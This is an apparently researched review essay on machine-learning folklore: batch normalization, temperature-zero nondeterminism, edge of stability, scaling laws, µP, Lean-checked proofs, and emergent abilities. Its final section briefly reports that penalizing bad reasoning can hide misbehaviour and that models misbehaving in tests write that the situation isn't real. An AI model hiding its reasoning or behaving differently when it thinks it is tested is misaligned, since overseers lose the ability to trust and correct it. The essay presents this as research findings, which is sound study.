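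In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) used internal covariate shift as their main example of speculation presented as explanation. The 2015 paper seemed to state technical facts, but it never specified how to measure the change in distribution, so nobody could say whether the claim was true. Other researchers repeated it anyway, and one paper called the problem "well-known". The name was also confusing, because in statistics covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, which is not what happens inside a network. Lipton and Steinhardt criticized passages in their own papers too. They had no objection to speculation that was clearly labelled, and they praised the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its long comparison with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation".

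The formula itself gives some reason to doubt the accepted explanation. The next layer receives y, whose mean and spread depend on β and γ. These change throughout training, so batch normalization does not keep the distribution of that layer's inputs fixed.

### Adding the shift back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation by reintroducing the instability that batch normalization was thought to remove.

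The MIT team trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added after each normalization step. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in the network without normalization. If stable inputs made training fast, the noisy network should have been the slowest, but it trained almost as fast as the batch-normalized network without noise and much faster than the unnormalized one. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network prevented it from training at all.

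A defender of the old explanation could reply that the next normalization step removes much of the added shift, so it never builds up through the network. Santurkar and colleagues also had a more direct test. They formalized internal covariate shift as the amount by which a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update:

shift = ‖gradient before the earlier layers update − gradient after‖

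By this measure, networks with batch normalization had about as much shift as networks without it, and often more. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer network without nonlinearities, which had almost no shift when unnormalized. With batch normalization, the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained much better. Shift could be defined in other ways, but nobody had offered a better definition under which the original claim held.

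A third piece of evidence is that some other ways of rescaling the activations sped up training about as much as batch normalization, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in an unnormalized network.

### The replacement has trouble too

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that its slope changes less from one point to the next. A gradient is then a reliable guide over a longer distance, and training can take larger steps. They proved a bound on the gradient with respect to a layer's outputs:

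new gradient² ≤ (γ/σ)² × (old gradient² − shifting part − stretching part)

One of the two subtracted parts would shift all the outputs in a batch by the same amount, and the other would spread them further apart. Normalization would undo either change, so neither can affect the loss.

This explanation also became popular, but *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported evidence against it. Gradient descent with learning rate η normally becomes unstable if the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, exceeds 2/η. In the paper's experiments, which used all the training data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, with or without batch normalization. Batch normalization therefore did not make the path that training took any smoother.

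Santurkar's plots were consistent with this. At a learning rate of 0.1, the measured roughness was about 20 for both kinds of network, which is 2/0.1. In another plot the normalized network looked much smoother, but smoothness there was measured over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. The difference disappeared at the actual step length. The normalized networks still trained faster at every learning rate tested. Smoothness over longer distances may explain why they can train with larger steps, but it can't explain why they learn faster with steps of the same size.

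Several other explanations concern step size. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes most of the benefit to higher learning rates. Without normalization, a large step can make activations grow from layer to layer until training diverges. Normalization limits this growth by resetting their scale at each layer. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to separating a weight vector's length from its direction, which lets training adjust the two independently.

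That separation also adjusts the learning rate automatically. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalized neuron doubles x, μ and σ, so the output stays the same. The gradient halves, and a step half as long turns a vector twice as long through only a quarter of the angle. The learning rate that matters is therefore

effective learning rate = η / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The gradient is always perpendicular to this vector, so each step of plain gradient descent makes it longer. If η is too high, the weights grow quickly and the effective rate falls. In *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, Arora, Li and Lyu (2018) proved that with a fixed rate for these weights, gradient descent still approaches a point where the gradient is zero, about as fast as the best guarantee for a carefully tuned rate.

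Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed a limit of this protection in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*. They proved that a batch-normalized model can train stably for a long time and then become unstable, before its growing weights bring the effective learning rate back down. Their full result covers only linear regression on data with uncorrelated inputs, and they don't offer it as a general explanation of sudden rises in the loss of large models.

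### Doing without normalization

A good explanation of why a part helps should make it possible to replace the part. In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, Brock, De and colleagues (2021) tried this with batch normalization. They worked with networks in which each block adds its output to an unchanged copy of its input, and found a substitute for each of four benefits that earlier research had identified:

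| Benefit of batch normalization | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Keeps each block's contribution small at the start of training | Fixed and learned scaling factors |
| Stops average activations from drifting away from zero with depth | Standardized weights |
| Adds noise that discourages overfitting | Dropout, and skipping whole blocks at random |
| Allows large batches and high learning rates | A cap on each gradient relative to the size of its weights |

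The drift in the second row is a change from one layer to the next and is present before training starts, so it is not internal covariate shift. The largest of these networks reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, then a record for models trained without extra data. A smaller one matched a leading batch-normalized network and trained up to 8.7 times faster. These results are strong evidence that the list covers most of what batch normalization does for image classifiers, and that the original explanation was not needed.

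Language models mostly use layer normalization or a simplified version of it, which rescales the values for each token separately and needs no batch. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a fixed S-shaped curve:

output = γ × tanh(αx) + β

The network learns α, but it never computes a mean or a standard deviation. In LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the final training loss was within 0.01 of that of the normalized versions. Zhu and colleagues had noticed that layer normalization keeps about 99% of values roughly in proportion and squashes the few extreme ones, and they suggested that layer normalization is important because of this squashing. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve that scored 82.8% on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% for layer normalization.

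These results refute the belief that transformers need normalization. They are weaker evidence against the internal covariate shift explanation, because the curve that replaces normalization keeps every value between −1 and 1, which also limits how far a layer's inputs can move. Alekseev (2026) reports in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* that gradients grow much faster with depth in networks that use such a curve than in normalized ones. In tests on small images, whether these networks trained successfully also depended more on depth and starting weights. So one benefit of normalization is that it makes training less sensitive to imperfect settings, which fits the explanations based on learning rates.

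### Temperature zero

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice the text often varies, even when users run the model on their own hardware.

The common explanation combines rounding with parallel execution. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result:

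(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing. Graphics chips split long sums among many cores. The accepted explanation is that if the cores finish in an unpredictable order, the chip adds their results in that order, so the rounding differs each time. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on a widely read programming blog, admitted having believed this "like many others".

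Willison was commenting on an article of the same name, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In their simplest test, which takes a few lines of code, they multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics chip 1,000 times and got results that were identical to the last bit. The calculation involved both rounding and a lot of parallel work, so these two together can't be enough to cause the variation. Some programs do add results in whatever order the cores finish, but the calculations a language model uses to produce text rarely do this.

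He and colleagues then computed the first row of a matrix product twice, once by itself and once as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results should be mathematically identical, but they differed by up to 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect, because each result is a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, that mostly cancel out. The difference was the same every time they repeated the comparison.

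Rounding can vary with batch size because the fastest way to add numbers depends on the amount of work. With many rows, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With few rows, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. A company that serves a language model processes requests from many users together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different rounding, even though the server would return the same answers if it received the same set of requests. This happens on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips.

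### A thousand answers about Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and every later token then depends on that choice.

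The solution is to make each routine add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For attention, this means fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier positions into four pieces of 250 to suit the number of free cores, whereas the modified version always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

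The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%.

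*LLM-42* (2026) confirms that both SGLang and its rival vLLM adopted the approach, but notes that if one request in a batch requires a reproducible answer, the whole batch has to use the slower routines. In one test this reduced output by 56%. Operators therefore mostly used the deterministic mode for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding every batch to a fixed size, which keeps most of the fast routines usable. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports that many fast routines already give the same result at any batch size, and that the variation comes from switching between them. Its system therefore fixes the few values that determine which routine is used. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

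Answers can also vary for reasons other than batch size. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), the experimenters sent every request alone, so no other user could affect it, and answers could still differ depending on whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the order of addition. He and colleagues had anticipated this case and designed their attention routine to handle it. The old explanation is still right in some cases. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some libraries still add in the order in which cores finish, and Thinking Machines Lab found the same in a common routine for training models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) therefore calls the old account incomplete, which is fairer than calling it false.

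### Why the explanations lasted, and what they cost

Both explanations began with something true. The inputs to a layer do shift during training, and the order of addition does change a rounded sum. Each explanation also described a chain of causes that was easy to picture, such as a layer adjusting to inputs that keep changing or processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. That may have made a test seem unnecessary, although the matrix test takes seconds. Everyday use didn't reveal the errors either, because batch normalization still sped up training and language models still gave useful answers.

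Internal covariate shift still appears in textbooks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches it without mentioning the evidence against it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the purpose of batch normalization is to reduce it, but adds in a footnote that the reason is "still debated". *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes it and the smoothness explanation as complementary. Even Chen and colleagues, whose networks have no normalization layers, say that keeping activations centred on zero may help by reducing internal covariate shift.

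The wrong explanation did most users of batch normalization no harm. Training sped up just as much for an engineer who believed it as for one who knew better, and the explanation had led Ioffe and Szegedy to a good method. It was less useful to people trying to improve on that method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) presents a technique designed to remove internal covariate shift without using batches. Avoiding batches made sense because they cause practical problems, but Santurkar's results suggest that keeping each layer's inputs stable was unnecessary. Brock and colleagues made more progress by working from a list of batch normalization's measured benefits.

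The mistake about temperature zero was also harmless to anyone who only wanted to know whether identical answers were guaranteed, because they weren't under either explanation. It mattered more to people who wanted to fix the problem. Someone who blamed a race between cores would have tried to make the cores combine their results in a fixed order, but the routines that generate text nearly always do that already, so the answers would still have varied with batch size. He and colleagues also warn against dismissing small numerical differences on the grounds that language models involve chance anyway.

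Those differences can ruin a training run. When a language model learns by reinforcement, one program generates its answers and another calculates how to update the weights. If the two round differently, the second program assigns slightly different probabilities to the answers, as if another model had written them. Thinking Machines Lab compared three such runs. Performance collapsed partway through the ordinary run. The run with a statistical correction for the mismatch stayed stable, as did the run in which the two programs matched exactly. One run of each kind would be weak evidence, since results can vary so much with the random seed, but Xin and colleagues also found that their standard run collapsed while their run with matching programs remained stable. Generating answers in the matching run took only 3% longer per token.

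## When does a rule of thumb become something one can calculate or prove?

The advice to divide the learning rate by ten when training diverges doesn't specify how high is too high. For the simplest loss, a few lines of algebra give the exact limit, and researchers have since worked out how much of that algebra applies to real networks. They have also found equations for two other rules of thumb, that bigger models are better and that each model size needs its own learning rate. Some of these equations are theorems about simplified cases, and others are curves fitted to measurements, which later measurements have corrected.

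### The limit on the learning rate

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x and has the shape of a bowl with its lowest point at zero:

loss = ½ × a × x²

The slope at x is ax. The number a is the curvature, which says how fast the slope changes. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − η × ax = (1 − ηa) × x

Every step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so x shrinks towards zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The learning rate η must therefore be below 2/a. At exactly 1/a, a single step reaches the minimum. Between 1/a and 2/a, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before, and above 2/a each step lands further away.

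If the curvature is 20, the limit on the learning rate is 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, which leaves about 11% of the original distance from the minimum after ten steps. At a rate of 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and the distance grows to about six times its original size after ten steps.

In a bowl with many dimensions, the same calculation applies separately to each main direction. The largest curvature in any of these directions, called the sharpness, sets the limit for all of them. Textbooks therefore advised keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally at 1 divided by the sharpness.

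### Networks that move to the limit

This advice assumes the sharpness is fixed, but in a neural network it changes during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reported that it rises to about 2/η and stays there. The weights then start to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as the algebra predicts, and the loss jumps. In a bowl, training would diverge, but in the networks the loss kept falling over longer periods, though it often rose from one step to the next. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

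Keeping the learning rate below the limit throughout training would be very slow. When one image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. To stay below the limit, the rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The supposedly ideal rule, resetting the rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness, also did clearly worse than fixing the rate at 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

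Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training doesn't diverge. Their argument is easiest to see in a valley whose width varies along its length:

loss = f(z) + ½ × S(z) × x²

Here z is the position along the valley floor, x is the distance from the floor, and S(z) is the curvature across the valley. The slope in the z direction is

f′(z) + ½ × S′(z) × x²

On the floor itself, x is zero and only the first term counts. Following it downhill leads into narrower parts of the valley, so the sharpness rises. Once the weights are bouncing between the walls, x² is positive on both sides, and the second term pushes them towards wider parts. The push strengthens as the bouncing grows, until the sharpness falls below 2/η and the bouncing dies down. Then the cycle starts again. With y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the equations are

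new x ≈ −(1 + ηy) × x

new y ≈ y + η × (α − ½βx²)

The constant α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared slope of the sharpness. The sharpness begins to fall when the distance from the floor exceeds √(2α/β). The bowl calculation doesn't include these changes in sharpness because a bowl has the same curvature everywhere.

Damian and colleagues proved their result for the case where only one direction is unstable, and assumed that ordinary descent raises the sharpness. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) extended the result to any number of unstable directions by averaging out the bouncing. Only the average size of the bouncing then matters, and they could solve for it because only one value keeps the sharpness at 2/η. The derivation is informal, but the resulting equation closely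 predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks. The equation still doesn't explain why the sharpness tends to rise.

It also covers only training that uses all the data at every step, whereas practitioners use small random batches. With small batches, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for the gap. Andreyev and Beneventano report in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) that the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η instead.

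In October 2026, Cai, Huang and colleagues looked for the limit in the pretraining of language models with up to 787 million weights, in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They took snapshots during training, replaced the real loss around each one with a quadratic approximation, and simulated training on it at various learning rates. They corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because the approximation diverges there at any learning rate. In one example, the corrected simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, so the real run was close to the limit. Most snapshots showed the same pattern. It disappeared when the learning rate had become small enough, as it does late in many runs, or when the batches were below a certain size.

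The 2/η limit is therefore real, but it's a poor guide to choosing a learning rate, because within a wide range the network's sharpness adjusts to whatever rate the engineer picks.

### How big should a model be?

The rule of thumb that bigger models are better became an equation in 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls as a power law in model size, the amount of data and the computation used for training. This means that each tenfold increase in one of these quantities cuts the loss by the same proportion. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's depth made little difference.

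The laws also implied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations: a multiplication and an addition per weight to process each token, and about twice as many to compute the gradients. Extra compute can therefore go to more weights, more tokens or both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended very large models trained on relatively little data. In their fit, the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute, so with ten times the compute, the best model would have 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times the weights but train on only 1.9 times the tokens.

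Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and concluded that weights and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The gap between the two laws widens as the compute budget grows. With a thousand times the compute, the earlier law gives 155 times as many weights, while the later one gives 32 times as many.

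They tested their law by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion, and four times as much training data. It did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and two other larger models on a wide range of tasks. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight, and that ratio became the new rule of thumb.

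The correction then needed correcting. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit a formula to all their runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If N × D is fixed, the loss is lowest where a small percentage increase in N reduces the second term by as much as it increases the third. The best N therefore grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power β/(α + β), which is one half if α and β are equal.

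In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data points from one of the Chinchilla paper's plots and fitted its formula again. The published values fit the recovered data poorly and disagreed with the results of the paper's other two methods, whereas the new fit agreed with those results. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500.

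| Source of the law | Power of compute | Weights for 10× compute | Tokens for 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, main conclusion | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published formula | 0.46 | 2.9× | 3.5× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit of the formula | 0.51 | 3.3× | 3.1× |

### Why the two laws disagreed

The usual explanation is that the 2020 team drew conclusions from unfinished training runs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the 2020 law as an extrapolation from early stages of training, and therefore biased towards large models trained for fewer steps. Hoffmann's team had offered a similar reason, that the 2020 runs did not lower the learning rate on a schedule suited to their length.

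Two studies from 2024 offer other explanations. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted weights. The team worked mostly with small models and left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 has about 26 million weights in the table and 19 million everywhere else. In a model the size of GPT-3, the table accounts for under half a percent of the weights. Leaving it out therefore understates the size of small models far more than that of large ones, so the best model size appears to grow faster with the budget than it does.

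In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 law and then removed the causes of its error one at a time. They counted the computation in the last layer, shortened the initial period of rising learning rates for small models, and tuned the training settings separately for each model size. The result agreed closely with Hoffmann's law, even without a carefully matched schedule for lowering the learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right to correct the 2020 law, but probably wrong to attribute its error to that schedule.

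The Chinchilla result has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the 2022 paper's model sizes could be read in three ways that differed by up to 15%, but that the choice made little difference to the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters.

Even so, few developers now aim for 20 tokens per weight. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. The refitted formula predicts that, at Chinchilla's budget, halving the model to 35 billion weights and doubling the data would raise the loss only from 1.974 to 1.979, and the smaller model costs about half as much to run. Meta went much further in 2024, training the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight.

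The laws are narrower than the slogan they replaced. They predict pretraining loss for one family of designs, but don't directly predict how well a model will do a particular job or how much it will gain from later training. As with the laws for the grokking delay, fitting the data doesn't reveal the cause. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists several candidate explanations for the power laws, most based on structure in the data, but says none can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

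### One learning rate for many sizes

Practitioners also knew that larger models usually need lower learning rates, so they retuned the rate for each size. Retuning is hardly possible for the largest models because a single trial costs too much. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, largely removes the need to retune by making the best rate nearly the same at every width.

The main idea follows from an estimate of how sums grow. A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n products, each of a weight and an input. The starting weights are random, so most of the products cancel and the sum grows as √n. Starting weights proportional to 1/√n therefore keep the sum about the same size at any width. Training changes the weights in ways that are correlated with the inputs, so the effects on the sum add up instead of cancelling. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of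 the size of its gradient, so one step changes the sum by about n × η. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of the step unless the learning rate is halved.

µP turns this into a formula for each type of layer:

learning rate = η₀ × width^c

For layers inside the network trained with Adam, the exponent c is −1. If a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the best rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.00025. Other layers have different exponents, and µP also makes the network's initial output smaller than usual. Without this change, a very wide network would train in the lazy way described in the section on grokking, with its features hardly changing from their random starting point.

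Greg Yang and colleagues tested the method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). With the usual parametrization, the best learning rate for a transformer fell as its width increased, whereas under µP it stayed nearly constant. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining.

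The theory behind µP describes networks of infinite width. In practice, settings tuned on a narrow network transfer to a wider one only if the best settings stop changing at a width small enough to test with little compute. The theory doesn't fully explain why they stop changing at such small widths. Later work has extended the approach to depth, with two candidate rules that divide each layer's contribution by either the depth or the square root of the depth. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the two rules lead transformers to different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which rule's infinite-depth limit matters more.

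Adjusting the learning rate for batch size requires a separate rule. Doubling the batch size calls for doubling the learning rate with plain gradient descent, but theory suggests multiplying it by only √2 with Adam. Practitioners still have to find the starting learning rate, η₀, by trial and error on the small model.

### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) treats results like these as the beginnings of the theory its title predicts. Its first line of evidence is that some simplified networks have exact solutions. For example, the training equations of a network with several layers but no nonlinear steps can be solved under certain starting conditions, and the solution shows that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. The second line is that networks become simpler to describe as their width or depth approaches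 infinity. The third is simple laws found by measurement, which include scaling laws and the 2/η limit. The fourth is theories of training settings, which include µP.

Fifth, different systems often end up alike. For instance, image generators with quite different designs produce almost identical pictures if they start from the same random noise.

The paper sets seven standards for the theory it calls learning mechanics. The theory should be derived from the basic equations of training, make precise mathematical statements, and give predictions that experiments confirm. It should also describe training, internal representations and final weights together, be intuitive and useful, and state where it stops working. None of the results above meets all seven standards. Scaling laws predict well, but nobody has derived their exponents. The equations for the edge of stability give accurate numbers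 but assume that sharpness rises. µP is the most useful of the three, but the sum argument above yields its main rule without any theory of infinite networks. Its success is therefore only modest evidence that engineers need the larger programme.

The paper also states some of the theorists' own folklore. Many of them believe that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. On this view, finite size saves money but generally makes results worse. The paper calls this the Discretization Hypothesis and says that a general benefit of finite size would refute it, if nobody could get that benefit in another way.

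Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades. The paper replies that today's large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that other sciences took decades too. Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too simple for us to learn about language models from them. The paper answers that partial theories already help, citing scaling laws and µP. This is fair for µP, but scaling laws came from measurement, and theory has yet to explain them.

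Its response to those who want a theory of data instead of a theory of training is that both are necessary. This is a large concession, because if the scaling exponents come mainly from the data, a theory of training alone isn't enough to derive them.

Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. According to the paper, AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the problem, and human experts will probably stay involved. That forecast looks less certain than it did in April. In September an AI system at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and in October another proof from the company settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in number theory. Building a theory of neural networks is a different kind of task, because someone has to decide what to measure and which simplifications to accept. But if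 AI can supply the proofs, people will increasingly need to check what those proofs establish.

### What a proof checker adds

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. Mathematicians use Lean the most. It can verify that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions are realistic or that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean could confirm the 2/a limit for every quadratic bowl, but only experiments can show that real networks move towards it.

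Statistics textbooks often cover technical assumptions with phrases such as "under regularity conditions". In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) used Lean to examine five standard arguments from statistics. AI tools drafted the code, while Coretto chose the claims and read the formal statements. All five published conclusions were correct. Coretto identified 35 conditions and tied nearly all of them to the steps that use them. The cited sources stated 22 of these conditions and assumed 9 without stating them, while 3 were artefacts of writing the argument in Lean.

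The last condition had no basis in the sources. It concerned a proof that uses the law of large numbers, which states that the average of many observations approaches its expected value. The law applies to a quantity chosen in advance, but the proof used it at a point that depended on the data, where convergence can fail. For example, let fₙ(θ) be 1 if θ = 1/n and 0 otherwise. For any fixed θ, fₙ(θ) is eventually always 0, but at the moving point θ = 1/n it is always 1. The sources contained stronger results that repair the step, but no statement that the ordinary law was not enough.

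Another of the five cases shows that Lean can't catch a claim that is trivially true. It concerned the LASSO, a method for finding the few relevant variables among p candidates. In an early version, Coretto stated that there is a constant c for which the probability of a certain failure is at most c/p. With p fixed at 1,000, choosing c = 1,000 makes this bound 1, which every probability satisfies. Lean accepted the statement and reported only that its proof was still missing, and it would have accepted a complete proof too. Coretto noticed the problem by reading the claim, and rewrote it so that nobody could choose the constants afterwards to make it trivial.

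Coretto picked the five cases to illustrate such problems, so the counts don't show how common the problems are. Similar problems have occurred in larger projects. In work by Wei and colleagues that Coretto describes, AI agents struggling with a theorem added four assumptions that the theorem's source did not support. Lean accepted the result, and the team found the additions only by comparing each assumption with the source. Lean also checked every step of the Navier–Stokes proof, but Bastounis and colleagues argued that the formal theorem establishes less than the accompanying paper claims.

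Researchers have also machine-checked methods used in language models. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 89 published algorithms into Lean-checked proofs with explicit assumptions. Of these, 26 concerned speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. Many versions are claimed to produce exactly the output that the large model would have produced alone. *AutoAssumption* proved this for eight published versions, including five for which it had been claimed without proof.

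The original method shows how such a guarantee works. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the system keeps a drafted token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, with probability proportional to p − q. Suppose the draft model chooses "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the large model would choose "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. The system keeps three quarters of the drafted "yes" tokens and replaces the rest with "no", so the output is 60% "yes" and 40% "no", as it would be from the large model.

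This proof is about exact probabilities, so it doesn't rule out the rounding effects that can make a model answer differently at temperature zero. But making the assumptions explicit shows which results depend on each of them. One version of the method, SVIP, varies the number of drafted tokens instead of fixing it. In the formal proof, only the speed estimate depends on that number, so the change can't affect the guarantee about the output. Sadalski and colleagues then changed an assumption in SVIP, and the resulting decoder was 4% faster when handling one request at a time and still provably exact.

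## Which beliefs about AI safety have been put to the test?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict its abilities or behaviour, so people working on AI safety have often had to rely on folklore. Three of their beliefs have since been seriously tested. The belief that abilities appear suddenly as models grow holds for some tasks, though often for a different reason than people assumed. Penalizing bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably remove the behaviour and can hide it. Models that misbehave in tests often write that the situation isn't real, but this explains less of their behaviour than it seems to.

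### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero and then jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models.

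This alarmed people concerned with safety. If the ability to do arithmetic can appear unexpectedly in a new model, so could the ability to help someone build a weapon, and tests on the previous model would not have predicted it.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo blamed the scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

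chance of a fully correct answer = pⁿ

If token errors are independent, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has an 11% chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right. The chance is 35% at 0.90 and 60% at 0.95. At 0.50 it is only 0.1%, so the model would most likely score zero on a 100-question test. Per-token accuracy can therefore rise steadily while the test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

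Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens were wrong, and the improvement became smooth. On a larger test set, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced seemingly emergent abilities in small image networks by choosing a strict metric.

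Their argument explains the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter. If a ten-step job fails whenever one step is wrong, going from 11% to 60% is a large change for anyone who wants it done, including someone with bad intentions. The argument matters more for forecasting. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate. Since the logarithm of pⁿ is n × log p, taking the logarithm undoes the effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

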